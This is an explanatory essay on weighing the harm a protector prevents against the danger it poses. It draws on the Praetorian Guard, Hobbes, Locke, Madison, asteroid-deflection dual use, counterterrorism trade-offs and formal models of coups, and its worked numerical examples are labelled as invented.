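# Comparing the risk of empowering a protector with the harm it would prevent

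## Why can a protector endanger those it protects?

Societies give some people and institutions unusual power to prevent harm. Armies exist to stop invasions and police forces to stop crime, and many constitutions let a government suspend ordinary law in an emergency. These powers can also hurt the people who granted them. A force that can defeat an invader can usually defeat an unarmed parliament, and an agency that opens letters to find assassins can also open a judge's letters. Philosophers, economists and military scholars have studied this problem, and writers on threats to whole civilisations have since taken it up.

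The Praetorian Guard is one of the best-known cases. The emperor Augustus set it up to protect himself, and his successor Tiberius gathered its scattered units into one fortified camp at Rome. In AD 193 the guards killed the emperor Pertinax 87 days into his reign and sold his office to another man. Cassius Dio, a senator who was in the city at the time, describes the killing in his *Roman History* (Loeb translation, 1927). Pertinax had paid the guards the 12,000 sesterces a man he had promised, but he had also stopped the plundering they had enjoyed under his predecessor, Commodus. Two hundred of them entered the palace with drawn swords. Dio thought Pertinax could probably have had them killed, since he had cavalry and the night-guard at hand. Instead, Pertinax went out to talk to them, and they cut off his head.

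Two men then bid for the empire at the guards' camp, one from inside the wall and one from outside, while soldiers carried the offers back and forth. Didius Julianus won by raising the bid from 20,000 to 25,000 sesterces a soldier. That evening he surrounded the senate-house with troops, told the senators that he had come alone, and got their confirmation. Herodian's *History of the Roman Empire* (1961 translation) agrees with Dio's account on the murder and the sale, but in it a day or two passes and the guards themselves shout from the wall that the empire is for sale. Dio is the better witness to events in the senate-house because he was there, though he had often opposed Julianus in court and feared and hated him.

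The guards had been able to kill the emperor Pertinax, but they could not protect Julianus, whom they had made emperor in his place. When the general Septimius Severus marched on Rome with a frontier army, the guards had, in Dio's words, "learned to live delicately", and the senators sometimes laughed at their preparations. The guards handed over Pertinax's killers in return for their own safety, and the senate condemned Julianus to death after a reign of 66 days.

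If Rome's emperors had kept a weaker guard, it would have deterred fewer assassins, but it would also have been less able to intimidate everyone else in the city. Anyone who arms a protector faces the same trade-off, and the hard part is finding the point at which extra strength adds more danger than it removes.

### The terms

A protector is a person, institution or machine that receives power in order to prevent harm to others. Its capability is how much it can do, including things nobody authorized it to do. The Praetorians, for example, were able to protect Roman emperors from assassins, but also to assassinate them.

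Expected harm is the sum of all possible harms, each multiplied by its probability. Marginal protection is the reduction in expected harm from the threat when a protector gains one more unit of capability. It often shrinks as the protector grows. For example, the first watchman on a street probably prevents more burglaries than the fiftieth. Net risk is the expected harm from the threat plus the expected harm from the protector, so more capability lowers it only while marginal protection exceeds the expected harm that the same unit adds on the protector's side.

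In a takeover, the protector, or whoever controls it, seizes power over those it protects. Abuse is harm or lawbreaking that stops short of seizing power, such as the guards' plundering under Commodus. Concentration of power is a condition in which few people can decide for many and few can stop them. A takeover can bring it about, but so can a vote in a legislature. Lock-in means that a political order or set of values becomes so entrenched that it lasts for a very long time or forever. How bad that would be depends partly on how one values the future it closes off.

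The guard's takeover in 193 was far from lock-in because Rome had other armies. Three provincial commanders, including Severus, had three legions each and wanted the throne. They could undo the takeover, but that meant fighting one another for the empire.

### Hobbes, Locke and the size of the two dangers

The classic argument for accepting a very strong protector comes from Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651), published as England was coming out of civil war. Hobbes started from the rough equality of human beings. People who want the same thing become enemies, and since each knows that the other may attack, striking first is often the reasonable way to stay safe. Without a common power over them, people therefore live in a state of war even on days when nobody fights. Nobody builds or plants, because somebody else may take the result. Promises do not help when nothing enforces them, and a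 small band of allies is not enough, because the protecting force must be so large relative to the enemy that attacking it looks hopeless. Hobbes concluded that people should transfer all their strength to one ruler or one assembly.

Hobbes knew that such a ruler could mistreat his subjects. In the chapter *Of the Rights of Soveraignes by Institution*, he replied that the worst any government does to its people in general is "scarce sensible" beside the miseries of civil war. He added that rulers draw their strength from the vigour of their subjects, and so have little to gain by ruining them. Elsewhere in *Leviathan* he gave a further reason, which has aged better. Anyone who wants to limit a ruler must submit to a power strong enough to do it, and the danger then moves to that greater power.

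In his 1689 reply to the defenders of absolute monarchy, John Locke agreed that people need a common judge but denied that they need one with unlimited power. He said that people who submit to an absolute monarch to escape quarrelsome neighbours are like people who take care to avoid polecats and foxes but think it safe to be eaten by lions. He argued that one ruler who commands 100,000 people is more dangerous than 100,000 separate people, each of whom a person can face on roughly equal terms. The ruler has far more force, and holding the command doesn't make the ruler's will better than anyone else's.

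Locke's alternative was to limit power to its purpose. In his example, a general may order a soldier to march up to a cannon, and may hang the soldier for refusing, because this power serves the defence of the country. The general may not take a penny of the soldier's money, because that would not serve the same purpose.

Hobbes and Locke disagree partly about facts that neither of them measured. Hobbes was thinking of the harm that everyone does to everyone all the time, and Locke of harm from a single source that nobody can resist. Which is larger depends on how violent life without the ruler would be and on how rulers behave, and both vary a great deal. Hobbes also compared an unlimited ruler with no ruler at all, which leaves out every limited government in between. But his point about whoever limits the ruler needs an answer, since a body with enough force to stop an army is itself a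 protector that somebody has to watch.

### Madison, Weingast and self-control

The best-known attempt to answer this question is James Madison's *The Federalist 51* (1788), an essay defending the proposed constitution of the United States. The founders had recently seen how weak their national government was. According to the University of Utah's notes on the *51st Federalist*, during Shays' Rebellion, an armed uprising in Massachusetts, the governor asked Congress for troops that it could neither raise nor pay for, so he hired a volunteer army with private contributions. Madison therefore put the government's strength first, writing that its framers must enable it to control the governed and "in the next place, oblige it to controul itself".

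Under Madison's plan, each branch of government has the legal means to resist the others, and its members have personal motives for doing so. The states and the federal government also watch each other. The plan doesn't need a greater power over them all, as Hobbes's does. Each branch only has to be hard for the others to conquer, and Madison wanted its defences to match the danger of attack. Hobbes would have rejected the plan because he thought dividing a protector's power invites the fighting it is meant to prevent. He blamed the English civil war on the belief that king, Lords and Commons shared sovereign power.

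Madison thought that granting defensive powers carried its own risks. When he considered giving the president an absolute veto over the legislature, he worried that a president might not use it firmly enough on ordinary occasions and that it might be "perfidiously abused" on extraordinary ones. Like the Praetorians' armed force, the veto could fail to protect and still be dangerous.

The political economist Barry Weingast gave the problem its modern form in *The Economic Role of Political Institutions* (1995). Markets need a state strong enough to protect property and enforce contracts, but such a state can also confiscate its citizens' wealth. People have little reason to trust a promise not to do so if the state can break it without consequences, and they will build less if they expect to lose what they build. A protector can therefore do harm without ever abusing its power, because people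 cannot rule out that it will. Weingast's remedy was limited government, meaning institutions that make the promise credible, and he attributed its success in England and the United States largely to federalism. Governments face a similar problem with their own armies. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma, because forces strong enough to defend a government are also strong enough to overthrow it.

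### Takeover, abuse, accident and capture

Protectors do harm in four ways, and added capability affects each of them differently.

Takeover depends most directly on a protector's strength relative to everyone who would resist. Doubling a guard of two hundred might barely change the odds in a country with a large and loyal army, but it could change them enormously where the guard is already close to a match for its rivals. Disarming the rivals has the same effect as arming the guard. Motive matters too, and Dio's account of Pertinax helps to separate it from capability. Pertinax had angered the soldiers by stopping their plunder and the palace freedmen by ending their licence. The freedmen attempted no revolt, Dio wrote, "being unarmed", while the soldiers formed a plot. One episode proves little, and the freedmen did leave the palace doors open for the killers. But the two groups had much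 the same grievance, and only the soldiers could act on it alone.

Abuse does not require such a margin of strength, since one officer with a weapon or a password can commit it. Capability determines how many people a protector can reach and how badly it can hurt them. Whether it does hurt them depends largely on oversight, meaning the chance that somebody notices and can punish it. Herodian blamed the guard's later revolts on the failure to punish the murder and the auction. But imposing oversight late can be dangerous. Pertinax tried to discipline guards who were already strong enough to kill him, and his attempt to end their abuses helped bring on the takeover.

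A protector with good motives can still cause harm by accident. Locke allowed that a ruler might have to pull down an innocent man's house to keep the fire next door from spreading, but an official who misjudges the wind destroys the house needlessly. A single error tends to do more damage as capability grows, since a stronger protector can act faster and on more people before anyone corrects it. Better training and information are also kinds of capability, and they make errors less likely, so a larger budget can make accidents rarer but each one worse. Good intentions do little to prevent these accidents, but competence helps, and so does having someone else who can check an order before it takes effect.

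Capture happens when somebody else gets control of the protector. Julianus captured the Praetorians with money. A successor can do it by inheriting an office or winning an election, and a thief by stealing the keys. A more capable protector is a more valuable prize, so more people will probably try to capture it. The risk depends on the motives of whoever might end up in control, and an institution's founders may never meet that person. Madison applied this reasoning to hereditary rulers who claim to shield a minority from the majority. He warned that a power independent of society may instead side with an unjust majority, and may be "turned against both parties". Capture can also end in takeover, as it did when Julianus used the guards he had bought to intimidate the senate.

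### Whether a protector is good and whether it should be stronger

Whether to strengthen a protector depends on what the added power would change. The protector's motives matter because they affect the chance of takeover and abuse, but they don't settle the question. If an honest police force already solves nearly every murder, another search power adds little protection, while officers could still make mistakes with it and a later chief could abuse it. A corrupt force in a town that bandits raid every week may still be worth arming, if the raids do more harm than the police could.

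*Politics and Economics in Weak and Strong States*, by the economist Daron Acemoglu, models a selfish ruler who diverts public money to his own consumption but can also invest in things that benefit everyone. If the state is too strong, he taxes so heavily that he stifles the economy. If it is too weak, he invests too little because he expects to collect little later. He is equally selfish in both cases, and his subjects are best off somewhere in between. Knowing that a ruler is selfish is therefore not enough to tell whether the state should be weaker. The model covers taxes and public investment, and it does not show where the best point lies for an army or a spy agency.

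Locke repeated an old saying that the reigns of good princes had been the most dangerous to the liberties of their people. Subjects who trusted a good ruler let that ruler act outside the law, and they were often right to, since the ruler used the freedom for their benefit. Then a worse successor claimed the same freedom as a right.

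## How can the harm prevented and the harm risked be compared?

Comparing the two harms means putting both in the same unit and over the same period, for example expected deaths per century. Let c stand for the protector's capability, T(c) for the expected harm from the threat and M(c) for the expected harm from the protector. Net risk is then:

N(c) = T(c) + M(c)

As the protector's capability c grows, T normally falls and M normally rises. More capability helps only while T falls faster than M rises, that is, while −T′(c) > M′(c), where the prime marks the rate of change as c increases.

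### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A society faces a 1% chance per decade of a disaster that would destroy it, and complete destruction counts as a harm of 1. Let T = 0.01e^(−c), so each unit of capability removes about 63% of the remaining danger. Let M = 0.0005c², so doubling the protector's capability quadruples the expected harm from it. The table gives the results in ten-thousandths.

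| Capability | Harm from threat | Harm from protector | Net risk | Net risk if the protector's harm counts tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.57 | 56.6 | 1.6 | 58.2 | 72.8 |
| 1.18 | 30.7 | 7.0 | 37.7 | 100.3 |
| 1.75 | 17.4 | 15.3 | 32.7 | 170.5 |
| 2 | 13.5 | 20.0 | 33.5 | 213.5 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 45.0 | 50.0 | 455.0 |
| 4.45 | 1.2 | 99.0 | 100.2 | 991.3 |

Net risk is lowest near c = 1.75, where a small increase in c removes as much danger as it creates. The two harms must change equally fast at this minimum, but their similar size there is a coincidence of the formulas.

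Now suppose the protector has grown to 3. Its defenders can truthfully say that it removes 95 units of harm and adds only 45. But the step from 2 to 3 removed 8.5 units and added 25, so the society would be safer with a smaller protector. Abolishing it would raise net risk from 50 back to 100, and would be safer than keeping it as it is only if it had grown past about 4.45. An expansion should be judged by the harm that step removes and adds. The totals show only whether having the protector is better than having none, but it's easy to use them to defend an expansion.

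In the last column, the protector's harm counts ten times as much. Someone might weight it that way because they think misuse is ten times more likely, or that a takeover would last far longer than an ordinary disaster. The best capability then drops to about 0.57, and above about 1.18 the protector is worse than having none. At 1.75, the best capability without this extra weight, net risk is 170, compared with 100 with no protector. So two people who agree about what the protector does can still disagree about whether to abolish it, because they weight its harm differently.

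The formula for M also guarantees that some protector is worth having, because M starts out flat and the first bit of power adds almost no danger. If M were 0.02c instead, every addition would create at least twice as much danger as it removed, and the best capability would be zero. M could also jump, for example when one more regiment makes a guard a match for its rivals. Checking the rate of change just below the jump would not reveal it.

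### The same sum in economics

Economists have used this kind of sum to compare institutions. In *The new comparative economics*, Djankov, Glaeser and colleagues (2003) compared the losses from "disorder", which private people cause one another through theft, murder, fraud or monopoly pricing, with the losses from "dictatorship", which the state and its agents cause. They measured both relative to a world with perfectly secure property, then drew a curve of the least disorder a society can have at each level of dictatorship. The best institution has the lowest total loss, and at that point one more unit of dictatorship reduces disorder by one unit.

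They illustrated the curve with companies that sell shares and might lie to investors. A society can rely on the companies' concern for their reputations, let cheated investors sue, appoint a regulator, or have the state take over the sale of shares. Each option gives officials more power than the one before and leaves companies less room to cheat.

Some policies, such as price controls, increase both dictatorship and disorder, because they let officials set prices for political reasons and also produce queues and bribery. Societies also differ in how good their options are. Djankov and colleagues write that Sweden can try extreme policies and still do tolerably well, whereas property in Albania would remain insecure even if the country struck a perfect balance. A society with poor options may therefore gain more from better courts or better-educated citizens than from finding the ideal amount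 of state power. The curve is a diagram and doesn't show where any actual country lies.

### The asteroid deflection dilemma

Planetary defence is an unusually good test of the method, because astronomers can estimate the natural threat from craters and orbits. *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions* (Sagan and Ostro, 1994) estimates that an asteroid must be about 1.5 kilometres across to cause a global catastrophe. It would strike with the energy of 100,000 megatons of TNT, end agriculture and probably kill more than a billion people. Such impacts happen roughly once in 500,000 years, so the chance of one in any given century is about 1 in 5,000. At 1.5 billion deaths per impact, the average is 3,000 deaths a year, compared with about 3 million a year from smoking at the time.

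In the most widely discussed plan for preventing an impact, spacecraft would explode a series of nuclear devices near the asteroid to nudge it off course. Sagan and Ostro pointed out that the same equipment could nudge a harmless asteroid towards Earth. They thought this would be harder, but not by orders of magnitude. About 60 megatons of explosions could make their best candidate, an asteroid called 1991 OA, hit Earth in 2070. That is slightly more than the yield of the largest bomb ever tested. They called the chance of misuse unknown "but probably much higher" than the chance of a natural impact. They had in mind fanatics, careless technicians and rulers like Hitler, who ordered the destruction of his own country in 1945.

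*The Deflection Dilemma* (1994), a chapter by Sagan and Ostro with Alan Harris and Gregory Canavan, gave the problem its name. Gerrard and Barber (1997), in *Asteroids and Comets*, quote its central point about timing, that negligence, fanaticism or madness could cause a catastrophe much sooner than nature would.

For a rough comparison using these figures, suppose that a standing defence would stop every natural impact and that a misused asteroid would do as much harm as a natural one. The defence then raises net risk if the chance of misuse is above 1 in 5,000 per century. That threshold is already low, and the real one is lower still because the defence could be built later instead. Sagan and Ostro expected telescopes to find a dangerous asteroid many decades before it hit, which would leave time to build a defence then. Building early helps mainly against objects that would be found too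 late for that, chiefly comets from beyond the outermost planet, which may be visible for only a few months.

Sagan and Ostro thought comets might make up as much as a quarter of the serious hazard, which would put the threshold at roughly 1 in 20,000. Morrison (2005), in *Defending the Earth Against Asteroids*, attributed 99% or more of the risk in the most important sizes to asteroids, which would put the threshold near 1 in 500,000. Both figures are too favourable to the early defence, because Sagan and Ostro doubted that anyone could afford a system able to stop such a comet.

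Gerrard and Barber, both lawyers, also concluded that a deployed defence would be more dangerous than the asteroids, although they thought some of the risks probably couldn't be usefully quantified. These views are compatible because, when the benefit is this small, one can reject a weapon without knowing the chance of misuse very precisely.

They also wrote to Edward Teller, the father of the hydrogen bomb, who wanted to test nuclear explosions on remote asteroids. Teller replied that the good from international cooperation against a common danger would far outweigh any harm from misuse. If so, building the defence might also make other weapons less likely to be used. Two examples that Gerrard and Barber reported from 1996 suggest the opposite. China refused to agree to a ban on nuclear tests, saying it might need the weapons against asteroids, and Russian scientists were reportedly considering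 nuclear missiles that could be ready for launch in ninety minutes. Neither case proves much, because a government that wants to keep its weapons can always find a reason.

### Search first, build late, avoid nuclear weapons

Searching for asteroids is the cheapest part of defending against them. According to Morrison, NASA's survey cost about $3 million a year and had found nearly 60% of the estimated 1,100 near-Earth asteroids larger than a kilometre. None of the known asteroids threatened to hit Earth in the next several centuries. Each discovery of an asteroid that poses no such threat lowers the estimated danger without giving anyone the power to move an asteroid. Morrison expected that once the survey had found 90% of the large asteroids, the rest would account for roughly 100 deaths a year on average.

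A catalogue of asteroids is also useful to an attacker. Sagan and Ostro estimated that with only about 100 known objects of up to a kilometre, one would pass close enough to be turned towards Earth about once a century. If all of the estimated 2,000 or so were catalogued, finding a suitable one might take no more than a few years. The search lowers T but raises the harm that a later deflection system could do.

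Waiting also carries risk. *Nuclear Devices for Planetary Defense* (2020) argues that nuclear deflection devices need complete testing well before they are needed, because they must work reliably after years in space. If the world waits, its first deflection attempt may fail. Sagan and Ostro assumed that waiting gives up almost nothing. That is plausible with fifty years of warning, which leaves time to test and try again, but much less plausible with five.

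Another option is to choose a less dangerous tool. The Outer Space Institute (2023) lists early detection, cooperation among all spacefaring states and a non-nuclear deflection mission as parts of the best response. A gentle push can be enough, because Earth moves its own diameter in about seven minutes, so an asteroid made to arrive a few minutes early or late can miss it. NASA's DART mission successfully tested a non-nuclear method in 2022 by crashing a spacecraft into an asteroid. Non-nuclear methods avoid the danger of keeping warheads on standby in space, but Sagan and Ostro held that their argument applied to other methods too, since anything that can push an asteroid away could in principle push one closer.

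The most detailed reply to them is *Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection*, a 2024 analysis by Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their charitable giving. (An SSSB is a small solar system body, such as an asteroid or comet.) Attacking with an asteroid is harder than defending against one, because an attacker has to hit one small target rather than just make the asteroid miss Earth, and has to stop everyone else from pushing it away again during the months before it arrives. Anyone with the resources to move a large asteroid could also make biological weapons for much less money.

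The point about cheaper weapons is a good one, because M depends on how much harm the new technology adds to what dangerous people can already do. For a state with a nuclear arsenal, that may be very little. Sagan and Ostro's "probably much higher" was a guess, and the reply gives good reasons to think it was too high. But the reply doesn't estimate the chance of misuse either, and a chance far below Sagan and Ostro's guess could still be above 1 in 20,000. The analysis also concedes that the danger could grow if people settle elsewhere in the solar system and some of them come to see all of Earth as an enemy.

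Morrison raised a different problem, which no estimate of total deaths can solve. Suppose an asteroid is heading for Country A. As a spacecraft slowly pushes the asteroid, its predicted point of impact moves across Countries B, C and D until the asteroid is on course to miss the planet. If the push fails halfway, the asteroid kills people in Country C, which was not in danger before. The attempt may have greatly reduced total expected deaths, but the people of Country C would have been safer without it.

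### Security against liberty

The same problem arises in the debate about counterterrorism. In *Terror in the Balance*, the legal scholars Posner and Vermeule (2007) argue that governments should have wide latitude in emergencies and that judges should not second-guess their security policy. Their case rests on a trade-off thesis, which Vermeule (2014) restates in *Security and Liberty*. On this view, some policies are bad enough that changing them would increase both security and liberty. Once a government has made all these improvements, it is on a frontier where more of one means less of the other. It must then choose the best point on that frontier.

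Critics object that liberty is part of security, or that many real policies are not on the frontier. Vermeule replies, correctly, that both points are compatible with the thesis. But the thesis says little, since it could be true even if every actual policy were wasteful, and it can't be used to tell whether a given search power increases security at all. The case for deferring to the government requires the further claim that officials will choose well without judges checking them, which is a claim about M. If courts catch some abuses, weakening the courts raises the expected harm from the protector at every level of capability.

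The frontier also differs from net risk in which harms it normally includes. A curfew takes away some liberty by design, and the frontier counts that loss from the day the curfew starts. Net risk also includes the possibility that the police may use the curfew in ways nobody intended, such as to arrest the opposition. A calculation about liberty can include that possibility too, but only by estimating how officials will behave.

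The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, in *Safety and security* (2012), objects to the idea that everyone gives up a little liberty so that everyone can be safer. Usually most people lose almost nothing, while a few lose a great deal and some lose their freedom altogether. The security is also unevenly shared. When a government shoots terrorist suspects on sight, people who resemble the suspects may be in more danger than before, counting the risks from both the government and terrorists. Waldron calls it "a bit of a cheat" to describe national defence as a public good that protects everybody and excludes nobody, as economists often do, because living in a country that nobody attacks does not make each person in it equally safe.

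Total expected deaths can fall while the risk to one group rises, as another invented example shows. In a city of a million people, each person has a 10-in-a-million chance per year of dying in a terrorist attack. A new policing policy halves that risk for everyone, but officers mistakenly kill members of a minority of 100,000 at a rate of 20 in a million per year. Expected deaths in the city fall from 10 a year to 7. The minority's combined risk from terrorism and policing rises from 10 in a million to 25, while the risk for everyone else falls to 5.

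Waldron asks people to look at "whose liberty, whose security" changes and to justify the result to those who lose by it, though he doesn't claim that such a policy can never be justified. His argument doesn't refute the trade-off thesis, since one could draw a separate frontier for each group. But it does mean that a lower total harm is not enough to show that the policy is justified. The people in charge of the policy may also be the ones who bear the least risk from it.

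In an earlier essay, *Security and Liberty: The Image of Balance* (2003), Waldron also objected that people tend to assume the gain in security. The image of a pair of scales encourages this, because when one side goes down the other has to go up. But a government can take away a liberty without improving security. T then stays the same while M rises, so the policy fails however much weight one gives to terrorism. Whether a power has prevented any attacks is a question of fact, which researchers have tried to answer for surveillance.

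Fear makes the gain in security harder to measure. Waldron thinks fear is part of insecurity, since people who spend their days terrified are not secure even if nobody attacks them. But he recognizes that some people might calm down only if the government locked up every young Muslim man in their city. Anyone who counts fear as a harm should therefore count it separately from deaths and injuries, so that a policy that only reassures people is not mistaken for one that protects them.

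### When the two harms affect each other

One can add T and M even if the two dangers are not independent, such as when both tend to strike in the same year, provided that each disaster does the same damage whether or not the other occurs. The sum is too high when both would destroy the same thing. If a city has a 50% chance of destruction by invaders and an independent 50% chance of destruction by its own army, its total chance of destruction is 75%, not 100%, because in 25% of cases both would destroy it. If each chance is 1%, the sum is too high by only one in ten thousand, which one can usually ignore.

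The relationship between the two harms matters more when one causes the other. Abusive policing, for example, may drive people into the armed group the police are meant to defeat. If each unit of harm from the protector in the first invented example added half a unit to the threat, the best capability would fall from 1.75 to about 1.5. An analyst who estimated T from a period when the police behaved well would miss this effect and recommend too much force.

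Public opinion can also link the two. Sagan and Ostro worried that a successful search would publicize thousands of near misses before it found one asteroid on a collision course. Frightened voters might then demand a defence against asteroids that were never going to hit, which would introduce a dangerous technology without protecting anyone.

### When nobody knows the probabilities

For most protectors, at least one of the two curves is a guess. Suppose that someone using the worked example cannot tell whether the protector is the ordinary one or one that is ten times as dangerous, and gives each an even chance. The best capability is 1.75 for the ordinary protector and 0.57 for the dangerous one. The best compromise is about 0.81, which is below the midpoint of 1.16 because too much capability does more damage than too little. Choosing 1.75 and getting the dangerous protector is 98 units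 worse than the best choice for that protector, while choosing 0.57 and getting the ordinary one is only about 26 units worse.

Uncertainty can also favour a stronger protector. Suppose instead that the protector is the ordinary one, but there is an even chance that the threat is ten times larger than it seemed. The best choices are then 1.75 for the small threat and 3.39 for the large one, and the best compromise is about 2.93, which is closer to the stronger protector. A complete comparison includes both uncertainty about the protector, which is a reason for caution in arming it, and uncertainty about the threat, which is a reason to arm it more.

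Waiting can help if the missing information will arrive before the danger does. Asteroids are an unusually favourable case, since a telescope can show decades in advance whether anyone needs a defence. An invasion may come with only a few weeks' notice, which is too little time to recruit and train an army, so a state that fears invasion has to decide how strong its army should be while both T and M are still uncertain.

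## When does a stronger army threaten the state it defends?

The guardianship dilemma is old. In *The Prince*, Machiavelli warned that an able mercenary captain will pursue his own greatness against his employer's interests, while an incompetent one will ruin his employer by losing.

McMahon and Slantchev (2015) argue in *The Guardianship Dilemma* that a ruler does not have most to fear from her generals when her other enemies are most dangerous, even though such enemies call for a strong army. They reason that soldiers who overthrow a government inherit its enemies, so a general considering a coup, meaning an illegal seizure of power by soldiers or with their backing, has to ask whether he would survive those enemies.

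### A ruler, a general and an enemy

Their model has two players, a ruler ("she") and a general ("he"). The ruler moves first. She hires the general, choosing how competent he is and which social group he comes from, and gives him military resources. The general knows all of this when he decides whether to stay loyal or attempt a coup. Then an enemy (a foreign army or a rebellion at home) attacks, and whoever is in charge has to fight it.

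Generals from privileged groups have less to gain from a coup because they already do well under the existing order. A general's outcome is b if he stays loyal and the enemy loses, on a scale from 0 (death or prison) to 1 (ruling the country). Attempting a coup lowers his outcome by c, whether or not it succeeds.

Both fights follow the same formula. If the general's competence is θ and his resources are m, his chance of winning is:

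θm / (θm + opponent's resources)

In a coup, he fights the ruler's own guard, whose resources the model fixes at 1. Against the enemy, he fights an opponent with resources T. (Earlier, T stood for the expected harm from a threat.) His chances of winning are p(m, 1) against the guard and p(m, T) against the enemy.

A loyal general gets b if he defeats the enemy and nothing if he loses, so he can expect b × p(m, T). A rebel has to win twice, first against the guard and then against the enemy, and he pays for the coup as well. He can expect p(m, 1) × p(m, T) − c. Loyalty is at least as good as rebellion when:

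p(m, T) × [p(m, 1) − b] ≤ c

The part in brackets is what the general would gain on average from a coup if there were no enemy and he lost nothing by staging it. The enemy reduces that gain, because the general may not live to enjoy it, but doesn't reduce what he loses by staging the coup, because that loss comes first.

Suppose that θ = 1, m = 2, b = 0.3 and c = 0.2. A coup then succeeds two times in three, and the part in brackets is about 0.37. Against a weak enemy with T = 0.5, the army wins 80% of the time. The product of the two is 0.29, which is more than c, so the general rebels. Against a strong enemy with T = 4, the army wins only a third of the time, the product falls to 0.12, and he stays loyal. With everything but the enemy's strength held fixed, he switches from rebellion to loyalty near T = 1.67.

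### What loyalty costs when everyone knows the threat

A ruler who knows the enemy's strength can prevent a coup by keeping the army small enough. The next table shows the largest army she can safely let the same general command, calculated from the loyalty condition.

| Enemy's strength | Largest army that stays loyal | Its chance of beating the enemy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.35 | 73% |
| 1.67 | 2.00 | 55% |
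| 4 | 3.11 | 44% |
| 10 | 5.70 | 36% |

A stronger enemy lets the ruler arm more heavily without risking a coup. The country is still worse off, because the largest army she can safely keep grows more slowly than the enemy does. The need for loyalty can also weaken the country's defense when the enemy is weak. An army of strength 2 would beat an enemy of strength 0.5 in 80% of cases, but the ruler can't trust an army that strong, so she keeps a smaller one that would win in 73%.

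McMahon and Slantchev prove that, in their model, no coup ever happens if the ruler and the general both know the threat and act in their own interest. When the ruler cannot be safe from both the general and the enemy, she chooses to be safe from the general. The dilemma still does harm in that case, through lost wars, which a researcher who counted only coups would miss. McMahon and Slantchev give the example of Muammar Qaddafi, who had taken power in a coup himself and deliberately kept Libya's army weak. He faced only moderate outside threats for most of his 42 years in power. Saddam Hussein, by contrast, loosened his constraints on Iraq's army while it was fighting Iran for the survival of the state.

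Competence and resources enter the formula only as a product, so a general who is twice as able and has half the resources is equally useful against the enemy and equally dangerous to the ruler, but costs less. In the model, the ruler always hires the ablest general she can find and controls him through his budget. This contradicts a common view that dictators prefer loyal mediocrities.

McMahon and Slantchev tested their prediction on Iraq's high command at the end of the war with Iran in 1988. Of 27 senior commanders, 19 kept their posts or were promoted over about the next two years, even though the war that had made them useful was over. McMahon and Slantchev could not trace four others. The result fits their prediction, but it covers only one dictator and a small group of officers, and a ruler can keep a general in his post while controlling him tightly.

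The formula also assumes that every resource is equally useful in both fights. McMahon and Slantchev concede that submarines and fighter jets may be of little help in a coup. They also consider that a very large army may be harder to turn against the government, because the plotters have to win over or neutralize more units. They mention the armies of the Soviet Union, China and North Korea as possible examples but think such cases are exceptional.

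### Misjudging the threat

Coups caused more than two-thirds of the unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002, which is odd if rulers can always prevent them. McMahon and Slantchev argue that coups happen because generals usually know more about the enemy than rulers do.

Suppose the enemy's strength is either 0.5 or 4. Only the general knows which, so the ruler must choose the size of the army without knowing. This table gives her chance of surviving both the general and the enemy for two of the armies in the table above.

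| Army | If the enemy is weak (0.5) | If the enemy is strong (4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.35 | 73% (general stays loyal) | 25% (general stays loyal) |
| 3.11 | 21% (general rebels) | 44% (general stays loyal) |

The smaller army never rebels, but it will probably lose to a strong enemy. The larger army does better against a strong enemy but turns on the ruler if the enemy is weak. Overestimating the enemy lowers her chances by 52 percentage points, while underestimating it lowers them by 19. Leaving aside what soldiers cost, she should choose the larger army only if she is at least 74% sure that the enemy is strong.

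A coup in this model therefore requires a ruler who arms for a great danger and a general who knows the danger is small. A large threat alone is not enough. McMahon and Slantchev suggest that such disagreements are most common in long periods of peace, when all threats are hypothetical, and least common in war, when the enemy's strength is plain to everyone. Two statistical studies they cite found fewer coups during wars or international crises. But an army at the front also has fewer chances to seize the capital, and the studies' own explanations don't depend on beliefs about the enemy.

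The model also helps explain why military budgets are a poor guide to coup risk. The political scientist Jonathan Powell argued in 2012 that better-funded armies attempt fewer coups, and his data supported this. McMahon and Slantchev object that a military budget covers both pensions and tanks. Pensions make soldiers more content with the existing government, which raises b, while tanks make a coup more likely to succeed. The total budget doesn't show how much of the money rewards soldiers and how much strengthens the army.

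### Why armies exaggerate threats and rulers keep enemies

The ruler can't learn how strong the enemy is by asking the general, who would say that it is strong in either case. In the example, a general who faces the weak enemy can expect 0.22 if he admits it and receives the small army, but 0.45 if he claims that the enemy is strong, receives the large army and stages a coup. A general who faces the strong enemy also wants the large army, because it improves his chance of surviving.

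In *Appendix C*, an online supplement to their paper, McMahon and Slantchev trace this problem to a conflict of interests. Armies want to control their own spending and appointments, while rulers restrict both when they think the threat is moderate. Officers therefore have a reason to misreport a threat if the truth would bring restrictions, and rulers who understand this may distrust even honest reports. A ruler can set up a separate intelligence service to check the army's reports, but bad relations between rulers and armies can still spoil the assessment, as Egypt's president Gamal Abdel Nasser found in the Six-Day War of 1967.

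If a strong enemy keeps the general loyal, defeating that enemy can be dangerous for the ruler. In the example, an army of 3.11 is loyal against an enemy of 4 but would rebel as soon as the enemy disappeared. The ruler therefore has an incentive to keep facing enemies, which may be worse for everyone else. *Appendix C* describes two ways she can avoid a rebellion. She can cultivate several enemies, so that defeating one leaves others, or she can keep a rivalry going and avoid complete victory. She may even provoke an enemy to frighten her own officers. This differs from the familiar idea that leaders start wars to rally the public, because the ruler's aim here is to keep the army loyal.

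Under the loyalty condition, a small enough army (1 or less with the numbers used here) stays loyal even without an enemy. The appendix therefore overstates the problem slightly when it implies that any armed general will rebel once the threat is gone. A ruler who could shrink the army after a victory would not need a new enemy to keep it loyal, though soldiers who expect cuts may rebel before she can make them.

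This behaviour complicates any comparison of the two harms. A ruler who keeps a war going lowers the danger from the army by raising the danger from the enemy. She becomes more secure, while the people who fight and those who live near the border suffer for it. The model measures her survival and not theirs. Some coups also remove rulers whom their subjects would be glad to lose, so a ruler's survival is not always good for her subjects.

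### Armies that can outlive the ruler

In McMahon and Slantchev's model, the general has to fight the enemy and gets nothing if he loses. *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* (Paine 2022) drops these assumptions for dictators who face uprisings and rebellions. An army can be disloyal by staging a coup or by doing nothing while somebody else overthrows the ruler. Competent armies often survive a change of regime intact, so they may have little reason to save the old one. Paine thinks dictators fear competent armies mainly because they might not defend the regime, and less because they might stage a coup.

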